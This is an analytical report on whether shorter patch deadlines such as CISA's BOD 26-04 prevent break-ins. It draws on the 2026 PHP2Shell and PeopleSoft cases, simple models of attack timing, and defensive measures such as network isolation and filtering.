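The longest delay was in PHP's own work on a fix. In 2024, PHP had its first external security audit in years. While fixing one of the auditors' findings, a developer noticed the memory problem. The security team suspected that attackers might be able to exploit it but found no concrete way. Every fix they devised risked breaking existing websites, giving attackers a new way to crash servers, or forcing changes to many extensions that other people maintain. The team decided by consensus and could not agree, so work stalled and restarted for months.

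Greig (2026) writes in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that PHP's officials took no action in 2024. This is harsher than the Foundation's account, but users got no fix either way. The Foundation calls the delay a structural failure and says the security team is moving towards majority decisions.

The 2026 audit changed the priority of fixing the flaw. Calif took only 12 days to report a way to run code on a server through it. OpenAI reported the same root cause on the same day, and Google's Wiz team followed on 24 August. The Foundation then assigned everyone who worked on security to the fix, and they eventually worked around the clock and through weekends, but the fix still took 71 days.

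The drawbacks that had blocked a fix in 2024 still applied, and OpenAI reported further ways to attack the flaw as late as 18 September. The security team also had many other reports to read. Between 1 July and mid-October it published 15 CVEs and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. AI-assisted research had exposed the danger but also added to the team's work.

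Constantin reports that OpenAI presents the case as proof that AI can catch such flaws before criminals do. Calif's report came 67 days before the first recorded attack attempt, but the patch came four days after that attempt. Earlier attempts may have gone unrecorded, since decoy machines record only the attacks that reach them.

### The last two days before the patch

PHP's developers had planned the release for 22 October. At about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, the two CVE numbers began circulating online. Calif had also mistakenly published a video of its exploit working against several targets. It deleted the video, but copies spread and helped others develop exploits. The Foundation looked at several programs that appeared that evening and found none that worked. It moved the release up to 21 October but could not publish immediately because the fix was still being packaged.

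Chainguard, which supplies ready-made software packages, had received the patch in advance under the embargo, as other distributors had. It published packages containing the fix early on 21 October, before the agreed time. Its customers could protect themselves sooner, but attackers could study the fix while other PHP users had nothing to install.

Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the early release by pointing to reports of exploitation. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that those reports are poorly supported. Amazon's record of an attempted attack four days earlier gives Lorenc some support, but nobody knows whether that attempt could have worked. The early release also left everyone except Chainguard's customers worse off.

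Until the patches came out, the surest protection was to take a website offline. The EU's cyber agency CERT-EU and Britain's NCSC advised organisations to take systems offline, and Greig reports that companies and governments did so with hundreds of websites on 21 October. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, writes that many sites went offline before the release as a precaution. A deadline that starts when a patch is released cannot require a shutdown before then, though India's guidance recommends something similar.

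### Five days before the clock started

*Patch PHP Vulnerabilities Now* (Hale, 2026) reports that, on the day of the release, CISA urged organisations to patch immediately but said it had not observed exploitation. CISA added the flaws to the KEV catalog on the evening of Monday, 26 October, and gave agencies until Thursday, according to *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* (Greig, 2026).

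By CISA's definition, which includes failed attacks on decoy machines, the clock could have started earlier. Amazon published its decoy records on 21 October, and FORSMILE's *【緊急】PHP CVE-2026-109618・CVE-2026-109619* (2026), a post on a Japanese technology blog, summarises them. Amazon saw one attempt on 17 October and several more on 21 October before the embargo ended at 14:00 UTC. Attackers were using exploit code within hours of the embargo ending. Amazon thought that more than one attacker was involved but did not know whether any had succeeded. *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that other security companies also saw attempts before the release.

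If CISA had accepted Amazon's records and met its 24-hour target for listings, agencies would have had to act by 25 October, four days earlier than they did.

CISA had some reason to hesitate, because it requires reliable evidence and much of the evidence was poor. Sophos and Palo Alto Networks both announced successful attacks and then retracted the claims. But when CISA listed the flaws, its spokesperson answered questions by citing the rule that attempts count as exploitation. It is hard to see why attempts were enough on 26 October but not on 21 October, unless CISA doubted the companies' records.

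Operators who relied on the NVD could easily have missed the change. FORSMILE found that the NVD's entries still showed CISA's assessment from 21 October, "exploitation: none", after CISA had listed both flaws.

Better evidence of successful attacks soon followed. *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* (Jones, 2026) reported on 27 October that attackers had succeeded. A day later, Marcus Hutchins of the security company Expel spoke of "by far the highest quality confirmation" of attacks, according to *PHP2Shell flaws exploited* (Constantin, 2026). But the number of victims remained unclear, and *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) reported on 27 October that the feared mass exploitation had not happened.

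### Would meeting a deadline have helped?

Suppose an organisation ran PHP on a public server and knew about the flaws as soon as the patches came out. Depending on the rule it followed, it would have had to patch by one of these dates:

| Rule | Due date | Days after patch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CERT-In guidance for exposed critical flaws | 22 October | 1 |
| Essential Eight | 23 October | 2 |
| BOD 26-04's three days for unlisted flaws | 24 October | 3 |
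| BOD 26-04, after the KEV listing | 29 October | 8 |
| Cyber Essentials | 4 November | 14 |
| PCI DSS | 21 November | 31 |

The third date is hypothetical because the full decision table was not yet binding in October. It also depends on CISA rating the flaws as automatable and as giving attackers total control.

An organisation that met any of the first three dates would have patched before the first credible reports of successful attacks, and before 25 October, by which time several outside experts had found ways to exploit the flaws. An agency that waited until 29 October was exposed during the first confirmed attacks. But mass exploitation had not begun by 27 October, so most agencies that patched on the last day had probably not been attacked successfully. Meeting even the late deadline was likely to help if larger attacks came later.

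Successful attacks came surprisingly late, given the leaked video, the early release of the fix and the AI tools available. The outside experts needed about four days, roughly the same time as between the disclosure of the PaperCut flaws and the first break-in through them. One likely reason for the delay is that an attack on PHP's memory must be precisely timed and tailored to a particular server's setup. A flaw such as the one in the invented file server, which needs only a crafted file name, would give operators less time.

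### Servers that may never get the patch

Organisations had to find out where they used PHP before they could patch it. According to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), operators spent the day of the release working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fixed package and how to tell that it was installed. Greig notes that it is also unclear how many US federal systems use PHP, and CISA asked organisations to inventory all their PHP systems, whatever the version.

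Many operators had no official patch for the version they ran. VirusTotal, a Google security service, identified 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them, or about 15%, reported a version that PHP's developers no longer support. The October patches cover only PHP 8.2 and later, so owners of older systems had to either upgrade, which can break an old website's code, or find someone else to patch their version. Only 85,000 addresses, less than 2%, reported the newest releases available before the emergency.

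These figures measure how much PHP is visible on the internet, not how many servers attackers could break into. Servers often hide their version, and some distributors add security fixes without changing the version number, so the true shares of outdated and well-maintained servers may both be higher.

Cisco Talos estimated that about half of vulnerable PHP systems may never receive a patch. If that is right, the 15% that openly report an unsupported version account for only some of these systems. The rest would be old servers that hide their version and newer ones that nobody maintains. Talos made the estimate around the day of the release, before anyone could observe how fast operators were patching. No later count of patched servers or confirmed victims appears to have been published, so the estimate remains a forecast.

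Whether the deadline is three days or two weeks hardly matters for these servers, because many belong to people who aren't subject to any deadline, and some probably have no active administrator.

Two days after the October patches, somebody publicly disclosed a third PHP flaw that lets attackers run code remotely. *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP's developers were still preparing the fix on 19 November. Even operators who had patched on time therefore had no patch for a publicly known flaw for at least 27 days.

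### PeopleSoft in June

Universities, governments and hospitals use PeopleSoft to manage staff, payroll and student records. Between 27 May and 9 June 2026, the criminal group ShinyHunters used a flaw in the software to steal data and extort its victims, according to Mandiant's *ShinyHunters Targets Education Sector with Oracle PeopleSoft Exploit* (2026). The flaw let attackers run code without logging in and had a CVSS severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

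Oracle published its alert on 10 June, 14 days after the first known attack. This time CISA took only two days to list the flaw. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-35273 (GCVE-0-2026-35273)* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, gives the listing date as 12 June and the due date as 15 June.

The attack ended the day before Oracle issued its alert, so even an agency that acted within an hour could not have prevented it. For an organisation that had already been attacked, the most useful part of the rule was forensic triage, which could reveal that ShinyHunters had stolen data.

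Oracle's share of the delay is unknown. Oracle (2026) credits three researchers at the security company TrendAI with reporting the flaw but does not give the date of their reports. If they reported it in early May, Oracle had weeks to act before the attacks began, but if they reported it in June, after the attacks had started, a faster fix could have protected only the later victims.

It is also uncertain whether operators could install a patch by the June deadline. The Record reported that Oracle released one on 10 June, but SecurityWeek's *Google Confirms Exploitation of Oracle PeopleSoft Zero-Day by ShinyHunters* describes Oracle's first release as mitigations. On 11 June, Help Net Security's *Oracle PeopleSoft servers under attack, Oracle pushes out-of-band security alert* reported that it was unclear whether a patch was available. An agency without a patch could still comply, because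 BOD 26-04 accepts mitigation in cases that require triage.

### The FBI breach

In September, ShinyHunters attacked PeopleSoft users again. *ShinyHunters exploiting workarounds for Oracle PeopleSoft bug, Mandiant warns* (Greig, 2026) reports Mandiant's warning of 25 September that the group had studied the defensive advice from June and was now targeting organisations that had used the recommended workarounds but had not patched. The group had installed web shells, small programs that let an intruder control a server remotely, on dozens of systems in sectors from healthcare to agriculture.

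An organisation could therefore have met the three-day deadline in June with a workaround and still been open to attack in September. The workaround may have been sensible while the organisation tested the patch. It became dangerous when organisations treated it as permanent, because attackers could also read the instructions and look for ways to bypass it.

The best-known victim was the FBI. By 23 September, ShinyHunters had claimed to hold personal information on thousands of its employees, according to Muncaster (2026) in *ShinyHunters Claims FBI Hack Via PeopleSoft Zero Day*. The stolen data included descriptions of named employees' counterintelligence jobs, home addresses of people who handle human intelligence, and medical and psychiatric records, as Winter and Satter (2026) report in *Exclusive-Accenture contractor removed from FBI following damaging data breach, sources say*.

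| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 10 June 2026 | Oracle publishes its alert |
| 12 June | CISA lists the flaw |
| 15 June | CISA's due date |
| By 23 September | ShinyHunters claims to have hacked the FBI |
| 25 September | Mandiant warns of the renewed attacks on PeopleSoft |
| 5 October | The FBI removes a contractor |

ShinyHunters said it had used a zero-day. If so, no patch deadline could have prevented the breach. But the FBI's cyber chief, Brett Leatherman, said a contractor had failed to install a patch issued specifically to secure the platform. He named neither the platform nor the company, but two sources told Winter and Satter that they were PeopleSoft and Accenture. The FBI has not publicly identified the flaw. It is most likely the June flaw, because Mandiant found ShinyHunters exploiting it that month.

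On that reading, about 100 days passed between CISA's due date and the group's claim. An operator who installed the patch within two weeks, or even two months, would have been safe from this attack. The three-day limit was stricter than necessary for the FBI's site, although nobody could have known that in June.

The reason for the missed patch is not public. Woollacott (2026), in *Accenture contractor removed over blunder in lead up to FBI breach*, quotes security specialist David Neeson, who suggests that the contractor may have had a good reason, such as a possible effect on another critical system. That could justify some delay for testing, but hardly leaving a site with such data reachable from the internet for more than three months, unless the contractor had other protection in place and believed it was enough.

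DiMolfetta (2026), in *FBI removes Accenture contractor after missed security patch led to breach*, reports that the bureau's cyber chief blamed the contractor. But an organisation that depends on one person to install a patch also needs somebody to check that it was installed. An external scan might have found the site, although many agencies had blocked CISA's scanners. It is unknown whether Accenture's contract required it to meet CISA's deadlines, and the contract may well have been older than BOD 26-04.

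### Which delay mattered most?

The operator's delay was decisive at the FBI. CISA had listed the flaw within two days and a patch existed, but for some reason nobody installed it. Neither CISA nor the operators could have acted in time to protect the universities attacked in June. Only an earlier warning or patch from Oracle might have helped them.

PHP2Shell involved all three kinds of delay. PHP's developers took 71 days after Calif's report, on top of the time lost since 2024. CISA took another five days to set a patching deadline. The operators' delay is the hardest to measure, but if Talos is right, half of the vulnerable servers will stay unpatched for as long as they are in use.

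A shorter CISA deadline would have changed little in any of these cases. Giving agencies one day instead of three would have moved the PHP deadline from 29 October to 27 October and the PeopleSoft deadline from 15 June to 13 June. The earlier PeopleSoft deadline would still have been too late for the universities attacked before 10 June, and it would not have helped a site that was still unpatched in September. Listing the PHP flaws four days earlier, on 22 October, would have brought the deadline forward by four days and still given agencies three days to patch.

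These cases became famous because something went wrong, so they probably make deadlines look less useful than they are. If an agency patched PeopleSoft by 15 June and ShinyHunters failed to break into its server in September, the attempt would not have made the news.

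## How much harm can a shorter deadline prevent?

A patch deadline prevents a break-in only if it makes an operator patch before the attacker arrives. The number of break-ins therefore depends on when attacks come and how many systems are still unpatched at that time:

expected break-ins = sum over all days of (break-ins that day if nobody had patched) × (share of systems still unpatched)

If attackers would have broken into 100 servers on a given day with no patching, but operators have patched 70% of all servers by then, the attackers break into about 30. Before the patch comes out, every server is unpatched, so no deadline can reduce break-ins during that period.

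The figures in this example are invented. If nobody ever patched a certain flaw, 20% of the break-ins would happen before the patch was released, 30% in the first three days after release, 25% between day 3 and day 14, and 25% later. The example assumes that operators who comply with a deadline patch on the last permitted day and that the others never patch. A 14-day deadline that everyone meets then prevents 25% of the break-ins, and a three-day deadline that everyone meets prevents 50%. If only 40% of operators meet the three-day deadline, it prevents 40% of that 50%, or 20%, which is less than the 14-day deadline prevents with full compliance.

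The last column of the table shows the result if the clock starts five days after the patch, assuming that attacks come at an even pace within each period and that the late ones are spread over 100 days.

| Rule | Break-ins prevented, clock starts with the patch | Break-ins prevented, clock starts five days later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days, everyone complies | 25% | 24% |
| 3 days, 40% comply | 20% | 15% |
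| 3 days, everyone complies | 50% | 39% |

In this example, starting five days late hardly affects the 14-day rule but reduces the benefit of the three-day rule by 11 percentage points. Cutting the deadline from three days to one while keeping the late start would recover less than half of that loss. CISA also took five days to list the PHP flaws of October 2026.

The result for 40% compliance depends heavily on the assumption that late operators never patch. If the other 60% miss the three-day deadline but patch by day 14, the rule prevents 35% of the harm, compared with 25% under the slower rule. A shorter deadline does worse only if it makes some operators patch later than they otherwise would, for instance because they give up on a date they can't meet. Even 40% compliance may be optimistic for a three-day deadline, since the organisations in Qualys's records closed at most 40% of instances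 within a week.

The model needs more than an average repair time. *Mean Time to Remediate Is Not a Fielding Model* (2026) warns that repair times often have a long tail and depend on release calendars. Suppose one operator patches all 100 of its servers on day 10, while another patches 90 on day 1 and the last ten on day 91. Both average ten days, but with the attack pattern above, the first operator avoids 34% of the break-ins and the second about 64%.

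The model also counts break-ins but doesn't measure the damage each one does. In the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, attackers went unnoticed for a median of 14 days. Forensic triage can shorten that time even when the patch came too late, but it helps less against attackers who copy the data in the first hour.

### When speed stops mattering

Different attack patterns lead to very different conclusions about the same deadlines. The next table compares the example with two more invented patterns.

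| Pattern | Before the patch | Days 0–3 | Days 3–14 | Later | Prevented: 14 days, all comply | Prevented: 3 days, all comply | Prevented: 3 days, 40% comply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixed | 20% | 30% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% | 20% |
| Early | 60% | 35% | 3% | 2% | 2% | 5% | 2% |
| Long tail | 5% | 5% | 20% | 70% | 70% | 90% | 36% |

If nearly all attacks come before the patch or within hours of it, as in the June 2026 theft from universities through PeopleSoft, deadlines are almost useless, however well operators comply. If many attacks come long after the patch, deadlines are very useful, but compliance matters more than speed. A three-day rule then needs 78% compliance to prevent as much harm as a 14-day rule that everyone meets, compared with 50% in the mixed pattern.

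If everyone complies, cutting the deadline from 14 days to three prevents only the attacks that would have come between day three and day 14. AI could increase the share of attacks in that window by moving them from the second month to the second week, or reduce it by moving them from the second week to the first day.

Real flaws often attract both an early wave of attacks and a long tail of later ones. *Internet-Scale Measurement of React2Shell Exploitation Using an Active Network Telescope* (2026) studied attacks on a flaw in a web framework using a network telescope, a range of otherwise unused internet addresses that records the traffic sent to it. Automated probing began soon after disclosure and escalated. Singh, Yadav and V. (2026), in *A Longitudinal Measurement Study of Log4Shell Exploitation from a Reactive Network Telescope*, used a similar instrument in India to record attacks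 on a flaw in Log4j, a logging component of many Java programs, from December 2021 to October 2025. By the end of that period, a smaller set of recurring sources accounted for much of the activity. Telescopes count attempts, many of which would fail even against an unpatched machine. But attempt counts are closer than victim counts to the input the model requires, because victim counts fall as operators patch.

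Mass attacks can also begin months after a patch is released. *To Patch or Not to Patch* notes that the WannaCry ransomware used a flaw for which a patch had been available for months. A 14-day deadline would have protected an operator from WannaCry just as well as a three-day one.

A shorter deadline may help most against attacks by ordinary criminals. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) cites a 2023 assessment by two British agencies, the NCSC and the National Crime Agency. They found that an exploit is usually widely available on criminal forums within a week of the patch's release, while 10% of devices may still be unpatched after four months. That assessment predates AI models that can write exploits in hours, so the first week has probably become more dangerous.

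Bonhomme and Dulaunoy offer a rough check on how much exploitation a deadline could prevent. In the cases where they could establish the order, the first recorded patch came before the first evidence of exploitation for 307 flaws (84%) and after it for 59. The true share with the patch first must be lower, because most of the exploitation dates are the dates flaws were listed in a catalog, which can be later than the first attack. The model requires a count of break-ins by day since the patch for a representative set of flaws, which nobody appears to have published.

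### What studies of patch timing found

*Software Updates Strategies* (Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci, 2022) comes closest to testing the model. It covers 352 campaigns by 86 skilled attack groups, many of them state-backed, from 2008 to 2020. Of the 162 campaigns that used at least one software flaw, 119 used only flaws that were already public. The paper also calculates how often a campaign would have succeeded against a company, depending on how quickly the company updated five common programs, including Microsoft Office and Adobe's Flash Player.

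| Update policy | Number of updates | Campaigns that succeed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every update, at once | 360 | 22–58% |
| Every update, after one month | 357 | 58–64% |
| Only after a published flaw, one month later | 44 | 61–67% |
| Every update, after three months | 350 | 72–75% |
| Only after a published flaw, three months later | 44 | 74–76% |
| Every update, after seven months | 337 | 86–88% |

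The lowest figure, 22%, is for a company that always updated before any attack in the same month, so it represents attacks that no patching speed could have stopped. It happens to be close to the invented 20%. Waiting a month raised the attackers' success rate to at least 58%, and waiting another two months added about 14 points, so even late patching prevented some attacks.

The study can't show whether three days is better than 14, because its dates are accurate only to the month. When an update and an attack fell in the same month, the low end of each range applies if the update came first, and the high end applies if the attack did. A company that patches within three days and one that takes two weeks would both fall between 22% and 58%. The programs also ran mostly on office computers, not on the internet-facing systems that CISA's three-day rule mainly covers.

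The main finding, according to Di Tizio and colleagues, is that a company that updated only in response to published flaws ran about the same risk as one that installed every update, with 12% as many updates. This supports prioritizing some repairs over others, but less strongly than it seems to. The company skipped updates for which no flaw had been published, while BOD 26-04 lets agencies postpone repairs of published flaws.

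Research on the best day to install a patch goes back to Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*. In their model, the chance that a patch will turn out to be faulty falls with time, as other users try it, and the chance of a break-in rises. An administrator should install the patch as soon as

(chance of a bad patch × cost of recovering from it) + cost of installing ≤ chance of a break-in × cost of recovering from it

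They examined 112 patches, 20 of which the makers revised or withdrew. That gave them the curve for faulty patches, but they had no usable data for the curve of break-ins. They based their well-known advice to patch after 10 or 30 days only on the faulty-patch data, choosing the points where the number of newly discovered faults levelled off. The advice therefore doesn't show that waiting 10 days was ever the safest choice overall.

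Beattie and colleagues' data weaken one argument against three-day deadlines. Faults took a median of 17.5 days to become known, so waiting until day 14 instead of day 3 could have spared an administrator at most 10 faulty patches out of the 112. Half of the faulty patches would still have been installed before their faults were known. The patches date from 1999 to 2001, and faults may come to light faster today. Beattie and colleagues also point out that waiting would become much less effective if everyone did it, since somebody has to install the patch first and discover the fault.

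### Does it pay to fix exploited flaws first?

These calculations all assume that attackers behave the same way whatever defenders do. Jiang, Oo and colleagues (2025), in *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules*, drop that assumption. In their simulated game, defenders have a fixed patching budget and commit to a rule for what to patch first. The attacker sees the rule and decides which exploits are worth developing. Under one rule, defenders start with flaws on a public list of exploited flaws, as the KEV catalog encourages. Under the other, they patch in order of a published score that estimates the damage each flaw could do.

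Repairing listed flaws first led to smaller losses when exploits were expensive to develop, while repairing flaws in order of score did better when exploits were cheap and the score was accurate. At one cost in between, the better rule depended on whether the attacker could respond to the change. Against attacks recorded under the old rule, repairing listed flaws first did better by 3.0% of the original loss. Once the attacker could respond to the new rule, repairing by score did better by 4.7%, mainly because the attacker changed how many exploits it developed. The ranking switched when the attacker believed that about 43% of defenders had adopted the new rule.

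The model's numbers are synthetic, so only the direction of its results is informative. AI is making exploits cheaper, which in this model weakens the case for waiting until a flaw is on the list. BOD 26-04 partly addresses this by setting a three-day deadline for some unlisted flaws. A rule that binds only US federal agencies covers far fewer than 43% of the world's systems, so most attackers have little reason to adapt to it unless many others adopt similar rules.

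Data from 2026 support focusing on exploited flaws. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) compared the large US firms that had early access to Claude Mythos Preview with Chinese firms that did not. The US firms' disclosures of flaws more than doubled relative to the Chinese firms', but he found no evidence that attackers exploited the additional flaws. The share of flaws exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the model's launch. A rule that treated every new flaw as urgent would have greatly increased the urgent work on these firms' products, even though there was little or no additional exploitation to prevent.

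Most of the fall came from flaws that attackers were already using at disclosure. Mosk thinks the model helped the firms find flaws before attackers did. If so, AI also reduces break-ins that happen before a patch exists, which no deadline can prevent. His data cover only a few months and only exploitation that became public. Chinese firms also disclose flaws under different rules, though he found similar results in a comparison with other large firms outside China.

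### What haste costs

Regulators who shorten a deadline face the same trade-off between outages and break-ins as an operator deciding when to patch. Suppose attackers are exploiting a flaw in a program that 100 organisations run, and would break into ten of them if nobody patched. With the mixed attack pattern and full compliance, cutting the deadline from 14 days to three prevents 2.5 break-ins. Suppose it also causes two outages, because organisations install a faulty patch that the maker would have corrected before the longer deadline. The shorter deadline is then worthwhile if a break-in costs more than 0.8 times as much as an outage, which it usually does outside industrial plants.

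The case for a shorter deadline is much weaker for a newly published flaw that nobody is known to be attacking. If attackers eventually use one in 100 such flaws, the shorter deadline would prevent an expected 0.025 break-ins and still cause the two outages. A break-in would have to do 80 times as much harm as an outage to justify it. All these figures are invented.

Rushing one patch can also take staff away from others. Suppose an operator patches one flaw on day 3 instead of day 14, and so never patches another that it would have fixed on day 14. If the two flaws are equally dangerous and follow the mixed pattern, the harm prevented by patching the first one early exactly equals the harm added by leaving the second unpatched.

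Compliance that exists only on paper is harder to detect. If a three-day deadline would prevent 50% of break-ins when every operator met it, and every operator reports meeting it but only 40% have patched, the regulator will credit the rule with preventing 50% of break-ins when it prevents 20%. *After Cheap Discovery* explains that organisations are tempted to put their effort into documents because outsiders can check the record of a decision to postpone a repair much more easily than they can check the repairs themselves, and because good records take less work to produce.

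### Obsolete, too long or too broad?

The best-known case against patch deadlines comes from the Zero Day Clock. OODA Loop's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day* says that Sergej Epp of the security company Sysdig created the clock. The section "Stop Patching. Start Rebuilding." in Zero Day Clock's *Call to Action* argues that scheduled fixes suited a time when exploitation took months, and that operators should now build short-lived machines they can replace at any moment. It quotes Google's Heather Adkins, who says her company tries to be able to rebuild any machine within a couple of hours. Among the supporters quoted on Zero Day Clock, Stefan Braun of the chemicals company Henkel calls the traditional grace period for patching obsolete and wants better software, while Marco Balduzzi of the security vendor Trend Micro expects autonomous systems to take over.

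Rebuilding a machine can remove an intruder as well as the flaw. But if the machine is rebuilt from the same faulty software, the flaw returns, so the operator still needs the patched version. Rebuilding is a way of installing patches quickly, and an operator that can do it in two hours can easily meet a three-day deadline.

Mayoral-Vilches uses the Clock's data to argue against manufacturers' update cycles, and says his argument holds whether or not AI caused the change. He is right about the first victims, but a deadline can still protect later ones. In the mixed pattern, for example, a three-day deadline can prevent half of all break-ins even though attacks begin before the patch.

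People who want shorter deadlines also base their case on how fast attacks happen. *Security Experts Discuss Proposed Government Patching Deadlines* (Alger, 2026) collected reactions in May, after Reuters had reported the three-day plan but before CISA published the directive. John Gallagher of Viakoo, which secures connected devices, called faster remediation overdue. Trey Ford of Bugcrowd also supported the plan, but thought a new deadline would feel like "theater" until organisations know what they own and what is exposed. Louis Eichenbaum of ColorTokens, which sells products that divide networks into small, separately guarded segments, considered even three days too long and wanted agencies to use such segments to contain attackers.

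*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes the more practical proposal that organisations set a target time for getting critical patches onto 100% of affected machines, then find out which of their delays are necessary safeguards and which are bureaucratic inertia. Cutting the delays caused by inertia is the least risky way to patch faster. The five weeks that the Australian health agency spent waiting for an answer about maintenance hours, for example, protected nobody from a faulty patch.

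Other specialists in Alger's article doubted that a reported cut in the deadline, from two or three weeks to three days, was workable. Morey Haber of BeyondTrust asked who would carry the burden "when timelines shrink but capacity does not". He also warned that software makers may not have a patch ready or may not have tested it enough. Matthew Hartman of Merlin Group, who has worked on the problem with federal agencies for a decade, feared disrupted services and incomplete fixes. These objections are strongest against a cut that applies to every listed flaw.

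CISA responded by making urgent deadlines both shorter and fewer. Its cybersecurity chief, Chris Butera, told reporters that defenders can't take weeks to patch systems that attackers can exploit automatically, AFCEA reports. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells data on which flaws attackers use, told CyberScoop that the directive matches his company's longstanding advice to concentrate on those flaws. *After Cheap Discovery*, which isn't promoting a product, reaches a similar view. It argues that if capacity is fixed and the number of flaws keeps growing, only choosing what to fix first still helps, and agencies would ignore an order to patch everything promptly.

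The evidence best supports imposing short deadlines on the very few flaws that attackers use, and rarely on the rest, because the drawbacks of rushing a patch are much the same for every flaw. This approach depends on choosing the right few. *After Cheap Discovery* objects that CISA's criteria mostly reflect how likely outsiders are to find and use a flaw, and that CISA set them when such discoveries were rarer. Under these criteria, deep design flaws in internal systems get the lowest priority. The criteria are also public, so an attacker with cheap AI tools can work out which kinds of flaws agencies are allowed to leave unpatched and look for those.

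## What can operators do when they cannot patch in time?

An operator without a usable patch can still make a flaw much harder to exploit. On 5 March 2026, CISA added a flaw in Rockwell Automation's Logix controllers, which run machinery in factories and utilities, to the KEV catalog. An attacker with network access to a controller can pose as an engineer's computer and change the controller's program. Rockwell Automation's *CVE-2021-22681* (2021) gives the flaw a CVSS score of 10 out of 10 and states that no patch can fix it. CISA still required agencies to apply the maker's mitigations by 26 March or "discontinue use of the product if mitigations are unavailable", according to Chemical Facility Security News' *CISA Adds Rockwell Vulnerability to KEV Catalog* (2026).

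Unlike patch deadlines, some protective measures also work against undiscovered flaws. The evidence for these measures comes mostly from official advice and individual attacks, so it is hard to estimate how many break-ins each one prevents.

### Taking systems off the public internet

Operators who cannot patch a server in time can keep strangers from sending it malicious requests by blocking their access to it. CISA's exposure guidance, described in CSO Online's *CISA asks CISOs* (2025), tells operators to list their internet-facing systems, ask whether each one has to be exposed, and disconnect or restrict access to any that do not. Johannes Ullrich of the SANS Institute told CSO Online that scanners find newly exposed systems within minutes, so operators cannot count on a forgotten server staying unnoticed.

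CISA's *BOD 23-02*, issued on 13 June 2023, made part of this advice binding on federal agencies. It covers the management interfaces that administrators use to control routers, firewalls, VPN gateways and similar equipment. Within 14 days of finding such an interface exposed to the internet, or being told of one by CISA, an agency must move it to an internal network or put a separate access check in front of it. CISA wants the check to be separate because a flaw in the interface may let an attacker bypass its login page.

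An agency that took its firewall's management page off the public internet in 2023 also protected itself against outsiders exploiting flaws in that page that became known in 2026. CISA can also easily check compliance with the rule by scanning for exposed interfaces from outside.

The Record's *CISA working with agencies to pull exposed network tools from public internet* describes a study by the security firm Censys of 50 federal organisations and sub-organisations. More than 14 days after CISA issued the directive, Censys still found hundreds of exposed devices of the kinds the directive covers. The agencies may still have been on time, because the 14 days start with discovery or notice and CISA had given itself 30 days to begin sending notices. James Cochran of the security company Tanium called the timeline irresponsible. He compared it to sawing through a tangle of wires instead of tracing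 each one, because a hasty disconnection can cut off staff who need the system.

The directive's main weakness is its narrow scope. It would not have covered the PeopleSoft servers or PHP websites attacked in 2026, and a public website has to stay reachable anyway. BOD 26-04 adds a broader check by requiring agencies to confirm their exposed internet addresses and domain names every quarter, according to CISA (2026). An agency can only confirm what it knows about, so NCSC's *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)* recommends scanning all the addresses an organisation owns, including those it believes are unused.

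### Replacing unsupported edge devices

An operator that puts its systems behind a VPN gateway still has to expose the gateway to the internet. It then has one device to patch urgently instead of dozens, but it can patch that device only if the maker still supplies patches. BOD 26-02, from February 2026, orders agencies to remove firewalls, routers, VPN gateways and other edge devices that no longer receive patches.

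Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices* reports that agencies had to update devices immediately where this would not break critical functions, and list the unsupported ones within three months. They have until February 2027 to remove devices whose support had already ended, and until August 2027 to remove the others they have identified. By February 2028, they need a permanent process for identifying devices that are nearing the end of support.

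State-backed attackers use this equipment as an entry point, according to CISA, FBI and NCSC's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), so these deadlines are long. Replacing a firewall means buying a new one and moving hundreds of settings to it. That can justify a deadline of months, but the old device remains at risk in the meantime. CISA can order faster action in an emergency. When attackers were exploiting flaws in Cisco firewalls in September 2025, CISA's *ED 25-03* required agencies to disconnect the unsupported models.

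CISA can compare an agency's inventory with its own list of unsupported devices. GovCIO Media & Research's *CISA Tells Agencies to Remove These Vulnerable Edge Devices* reports that the list is not public. A hospital or city that wants to follow the directive therefore has to compile its own from manufacturers' announcements. Replacing unsupported devices also does not stop zero-day attacks on supported ones, such as those on Cisco's customers in 2025.

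### Blocking a known attack

An operator who has to keep a vulnerable server online can put a filter in front of it to block the known attack. Specialists call this virtual patching, although the flaw stays in the program. The invented file server runs commands that an attacker hides in a file name, so a filter could reject names containing a semicolon, which often separates commands. An attacker might write the semicolon in an encoded form that the filter misses and the server decodes. A stricter filter that allows only letters, digits and one dot would stop both versions, but it would also reject harmless names with spaces or accents.

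NCSC prefers the stricter approach for industrial networks and recommends decoding hidden values before checking them. The filter has to decrypt any encrypted traffic, so an attacker who takes over the filter may be able to read everything that passes through.

A filter is useful while an operator tests a patch, because staff can add it without restarting the server and remove it if it causes trouble. It is less suitable for a flaw that attackers can trigger in many ways, and a rule written for one known attack is unlikely to stop an unrelated one. ShinyHunters returned to PeopleSoft in September 2026 after studying Oracle's workarounds, which shows the danger of relying on any temporary protection for long. An inspector could test a filter by sending harmless versions of the attack in several encodings. A regulator could also require operators to replace the filter with the real patch by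 a set date.

### Keeping one break-in from spreading

On an undivided network of 200 machines, an attacker who takes over one can try to reach the other 199. If the operator divides the network into ten zones of 20, the attacker can directly reach only 19, plus whatever the firewalls between zones allow. But if one administrator's computer controls all ten zones, breaking into it exposes all 200 machines. NCSC therefore advises operators to use an administration computer they trust at least as much as the systems it manages.

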